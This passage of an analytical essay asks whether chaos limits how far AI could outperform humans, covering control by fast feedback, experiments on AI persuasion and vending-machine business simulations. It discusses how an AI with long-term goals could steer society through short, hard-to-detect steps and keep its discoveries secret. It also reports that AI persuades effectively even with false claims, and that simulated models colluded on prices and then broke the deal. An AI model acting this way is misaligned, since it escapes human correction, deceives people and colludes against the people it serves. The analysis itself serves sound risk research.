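| Heads of firms with 10–24 employees | +0.4 | 675,000 |

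The people who make long-range decisions earn more than doctors but score lower on cognitive tests. Barak and Edelman argue that if processing information quickly were the key to leading a large company, the leaders would come from the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above average. They doubt that companies are hiring the wrong people, given how much they pay.

This is weak evidence about time horizons. Among heads of firms, scores rise with the size of the firm, although larger firms have more people and probably plan further ahead. The division into short-range and long-range jobs is also doubtful. A reader of the essay objected that mathematicians may follow a programme for decades, while many companies focus on the next quarter and many politicians on the next election.

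Jeffrey Heninger offers another explanation in AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023). If chief executives also need something like charisma, and few people have a great deal of both, companies will accept less intelligence to get more charisma. If success depended equally on 12 unrelated abilities, and the army test measured one of them, people whose combined ability was three standard deviations above average would score, on average, only 3/√12, or about 0.87, standard deviations above average on the test. This is almost exactly the score of the heads of large firms.

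On the same assumptions, an AI with average scores on the other 11 abilities could match those executives by scoring about ten standard deviations above average on the test, if extra intelligence kept helping at the same rate. Barak and Edelman deny that it would, but data on men who mostly score between 0 and +2 cannot show what happens at +10.

### How much of an advantage is left

Heninger accepts that chaos limits what intelligence can achieve, but thinks it unlikely that humans with narrow AI could compete with a superintelligence. Finding good rules of thumb for a chaotic system and knowing when to use them is difficult, and humans are also bad at many things that are not inherently unpredictable. He thinks the argument from chaos shows that an AI's advantage may be smaller than expected, but not that it is close to zero.

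A small advantage can matter a great deal if an AI can use it often. A competitor with a 55% chance of winning each contest against a rival will win a majority of 101 contests about 84% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 contests about 99.9% of the time. This works only if the contests are independent and no single loss is fatal. If everything depends on one war or one election, the competitor's chance of winning is still only 55%.

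Some critics object that if chaos is common and planning requires prediction, humans should not be able to carry out ambitious plans either. But humans have built cities and eradicated smallpox, so the world must contain enough regularity for planning. Anyone who thinks that chaos would stop an AI from going much further has to show that humans have already found nearly all the useful regularities. Nobody has shown this, and the claim is hard to reconcile with the expectation that human science will keep advancing.

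The objection works well against the claim that chaos makes superintelligence impossible or harmless, but less well against Barak and Edelman, who compare an AI with humans who have their own AI tools. Those humans could also use newly discovered regularities if their tools found them or somebody published them. An AI that kept its discoveries secret would have a larger advantage.

How much regularity remains probably varies between subjects. *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, an essay from 2026, points out that sports leagues use salary caps and draft systems to even out the teams and keep matches uncertain. Few people would watch a sport with predictable winners. A forecaster's small lead at predicting matches is therefore a poor guide to how large its lead could be on questions that nobody has designed to be uncertain.

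Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, asks whether an AI could become much better at prediction by rewriting itself. He lists four things that determine how well a system predicts: how accurately it calculates, how fast it calculates, what it assumed before seeing any data, and the data. A system's calculations cannot become more accurate than perfect or faster than its hardware allows. He thinks a system cannot sensibly improve its starting assumptions without data, which it has to get by interacting with the world.

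In Benthall's simple model of self-improvement, intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort put into improving it divided by the difficulty of improving further. Growth is exponential if effort rises in proportion to intelligence and difficulty stays constant, but only linear if difficulty rises in proportion too. He concludes that worries about runaway AI are misplaced and that access to data deserves more attention. But he does not show how close any system is to the limits he describes. An AI could improve enormously before its calculations became perfect, and one that acts in the world can collect data as it goes.

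### Steering without a long forecast

The most important reply to Barak and Edelman is that an AI could pursue a distant goal without predicting the distant future. A person crossing a crowded station looks, takes a few steps and looks again, without forecasting everybody's path.

The same method works on chaotic systems, such as the rule discussed earlier that replaces x with 4x(1 − x). If x is exactly 0.75 it stays there, but any small deviation doubles at each step. A forecaster who can measure x only to within 0.001 loses track of it after about ten steps. A controller with the same instrument can wait until x happens to come near 0.75 and then, at every step, add a correction equal to twice the measured deviation. For example, when x is 0.751, the rule would give 0.748 next, so the controller adds 0.002 and gets 0.75. Measurement errors will still make x wander, but only by about 0.002,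 and no correction needs to be larger than about 0.006. The controller can keep this up forever, although it could not have predicted the uncontrolled system beyond ten steps.

Corrections have to come faster than errors grow. Suppose errors grow at the rate λ, the controller acts at intervals of τ, and each correction leaves a fraction r of the deviation. The deviation shrinks over time if

r × e^(λτ) < 1

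The table shows an example in which the deviation starts at 1, errors double every day, and each correction removes 90% of the deviation, so r is 0.1.

| Time between corrections | After one correction | After three corrections |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.2 | 0.008 |
| 3 days | 0.8 | 0.51 |
| 7 days | 12.8 | 2,097 |

The controller succeeds if it acts at least every 3.3 days. Doubling how often it acts may therefore help more than a much better forecast. A commenter on *You can't predict a game of pinball*, Heninger's essay about the three disks, says that speed, better prediction and more power to intervene can substitute for each other. Fusion reactors, for instance, hold extremely chaotic plasmas in place with fast but unsophisticated control systems. Another commenter says that professional pinball players can keep a ball in play for days, limited mainly by fatigue. Heninger notes that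 people can partly control the weather by seeding clouds, but would have to adjust their actions daily.

*Prediction* (2021), by the economists Antony Millner and Daniel Heyen, models a decision-maker who can keep adjusting to a changing environment, at a cost. In their model, short-range predictability can be more valuable than long-range predictability, even when adjusting is expensive. A summary by the American Economic Association contrasts this with a farmer who has to choose a crop at the start of the season and can't change it later, and so needs a good forecast for the whole season.

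Some of the most important decisions are like the farmer's. A government cannot start a war, observe the result and take it back. Feedback also fails when the results arrive too late, as they may for a school reform whose effects take 15 years to appear. Other people are also trying to steer society. A commenter on Heninger and Johnson's essay pointed out that active controllers who observe and respond faster can compensate for a disturbance that somebody else causes. A government that noticed an AI's influence within days could undo much of what the AI achieved.

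Feedback makes skill at short-range tasks more valuable than elaborate long-range plans, which supports part of Barak and Edelman's argument. But feedback also undermines their conclusion that an AI with long-term goals would have little advantage. Such an AI could pursue its goals through a series of short steps, each using the short-range skills at which they expect AI to excel. The outcome would then depend on whether people could detect and correct its actions quickly enough.

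### Persuading people

Steering a society often means persuading people. Barak and Edelman are sceptical that greater intelligence would help much, and compare the task to talking a dog out of a bone. Heninger considers manipulating somebody by simulating their brain, trying thousands of messages on the simulation and sending the one that works best. If brains are chaotic, the simulation will soon diverge from the person. He concludes that people may be harder to manipulate than some fear and that the limit on persuasion may be fairly low, though he had not checked this against evidence.

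Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues have since measured how well AI persuades, in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). In one experiment, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. Elite competitive debaters moved opinions 8.3 points more than a chat about something neutral did, and AI moved them about 13 points more. In a later experiment, AI also beat professional canvassers, by 5.9 points. None of the 275 people who acted as persuaders in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as AI's average.

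The AI systems won mainly by supplying more information, about 37 checkable claims per conversation, which did not require simulating anyone's brain. When the researchers limited the AI to messages of human length and speed, it made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones. Tailoring arguments to the individual matters little. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 language models on 76,977 people and found that information about the listener added only 0.43 points.

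Heninger was therefore probably right that simulating a person is not the way to become very persuasive. The evidence on how persuasive an AI could become is mixed. AI is already more persuasive than the best humans tested, but its effects are limited and mostly fade. When the researchers contacted participants again after five to ten months, the effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders from 7.3 to a statistically undetectable 0.4. An AI could talk to people repeatedly, which might make up for the fading, but nobody in these experiments had to be persuaded to join the conversation.

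Persuasion can change behaviour as well as opinions. In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and professional fundraisers raised it by 7 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

### Two predictions about the limits

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, accepts that some things will stay unpredictable but expects AI to be extremely powerful. In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he imagined millions of copies of an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. *Marginal Returns to Intelligence*, an online simulator based on the essay, lists the five factors he thought would limit such an AI: experiments take time, some problems need new data, some systems are intrinsically complex, people may resist or have to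 stay involved, and the laws of physics set hard limits. On intrinsic complexity, he wrote that even a very powerful AI could generally predict a chaotic system only slightly further ahead than today's humans and computers can.

Amodei nevertheless expected AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. The two views are compatible, because a biologist can find a drug that works without predicting every molecule in a body. In a LessWrong discussion of *Machines of Loving Grace*, a commenter doubted that anyone could be confident that most of these limits are impossible to get around. As noted in the discussion, Amodei himself attributes the greatest advances in biology to a few tools for measuring and intervening, which let researchers make progress despite the complexity. It is an open question whether politics or economics has similar tools still to be discovered.

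In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not be able to "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans worked in teams with simple automated tools. Their reason, as summarised in Basis Point Insight's *Artificial Intelligence*, is that such tasks have a high irreducible error, which leaves little room for improvement.

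This prediction has held so far, because the best AI systems have matched professional forecasters but not clearly beaten them. Results from the next few years will test it much better. Narayanan and Kapoor made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. The donation experiment hardly tests this, since giving a few pence to charity costs little and many people are glad to do it.

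### AI systems that run businesses

Barak and Edelman wrote when no AI could run even a small business for long. Researchers have since built simulated businesses to test this ability. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), a language model managed one vending machine, which required ordering stock, setting prices and paying fees. Some runs were very profitable, but every model had runs that collapsed. A model might treat an order as delivered before it had arrived, then turn to irrelevant activity or stop managing the machine.

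A later version lasts a simulated year and, according to Epoch AI, includes dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who want refunds. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports a test in which three models ran competing vending machines and could email each other. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182.

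Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *AutoVend*. Each AI managed 20 vending machines for 180 simulated days, with 40,000 yuan to start and 1,372 products to choose from. Sales records from real machines determined much of the simulated demand. New stock took three days to arrive, and every visit to refill a machine cost 35 yuan. The researchers compared five models with a simple program that set stock levels from the last 30 days of sales, refilled machines weekly and tried small price changes.

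| Manager | Average final assets (yuan) |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309,000 |
| Simple program | 211,000 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148,000 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 134,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103,000 |
| Kimi K3 | 92,000 |

Every run made a profit, but only GPT-6.1 Sol beat the simple program, and it did so in all three of its runs. The other four results seem to support Barak and Edelman's view that simple rules do about as well as sophisticated reasoning over long periods. However, many of the models' mistakes had nothing to do with unpredictability. Kimi K3 once sent 49 restocking requests for products the warehouse did not have enough of, and all of them failed. DeepSeek's model paid for a visit to a machine that had earned only about 5 yuan since the previous visit. Better models could avoid such mistakes without forecasting more accurately.

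GPT-6.1 Sol's result shows how much an AI can achieve without long forecasts. In the simulation, a random factor raises or lowers each machine's demand every day. Its correlation from one day to the next is only about 0.2, so an unusually good Monday is almost no help in predicting Friday's demand. GPT-6.1 Sol still increased its assets nearly eightfold and made about 58% more profit than the simple program by repeatedly checking sales and adjusting. But customers' underlying tastes stayed the same for all 180 days, and no competitor tried to win those customers over. A real company also has to survive changes that don't show up in its past sales data.

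Strategy games also require players to predict their opponents. In November 2022, the month Barak and Edelman published their essay, Meta announced Cicero, an AI that plays the board game Diplomacy, in which seven players negotiate in private, form alliances and often betray each other. In 40 online games against people, Cicero scored more than twice the average and ranked in the top 10% of those who had played more than once. It predicted the other players' next moves and revised its plan every turn. But Diplomacy has fixed rules, and a computer can practise it millions of times, an advantage that Barak and Edelman said real-world strategy lacks.

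None of these tests compares an AI working alone with a human who has AI advisers, the comparison that Barak and Edelman's argument depends on. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) describes the closest evidence, a contest to predict the success of technology ventures. AI outperformed the human participants, and according to the University of Michigan, adding a human to the AI made its predictions worse. The same happened in chess, where teams of humans and computers beat computers alone until the programs became too strong for the humans to contribute. But picking promising ventures is much easier to score than running one for ten years, and a company's board might have good reasons to keep a human in charge even if that made the company's forecasts slightly worse.
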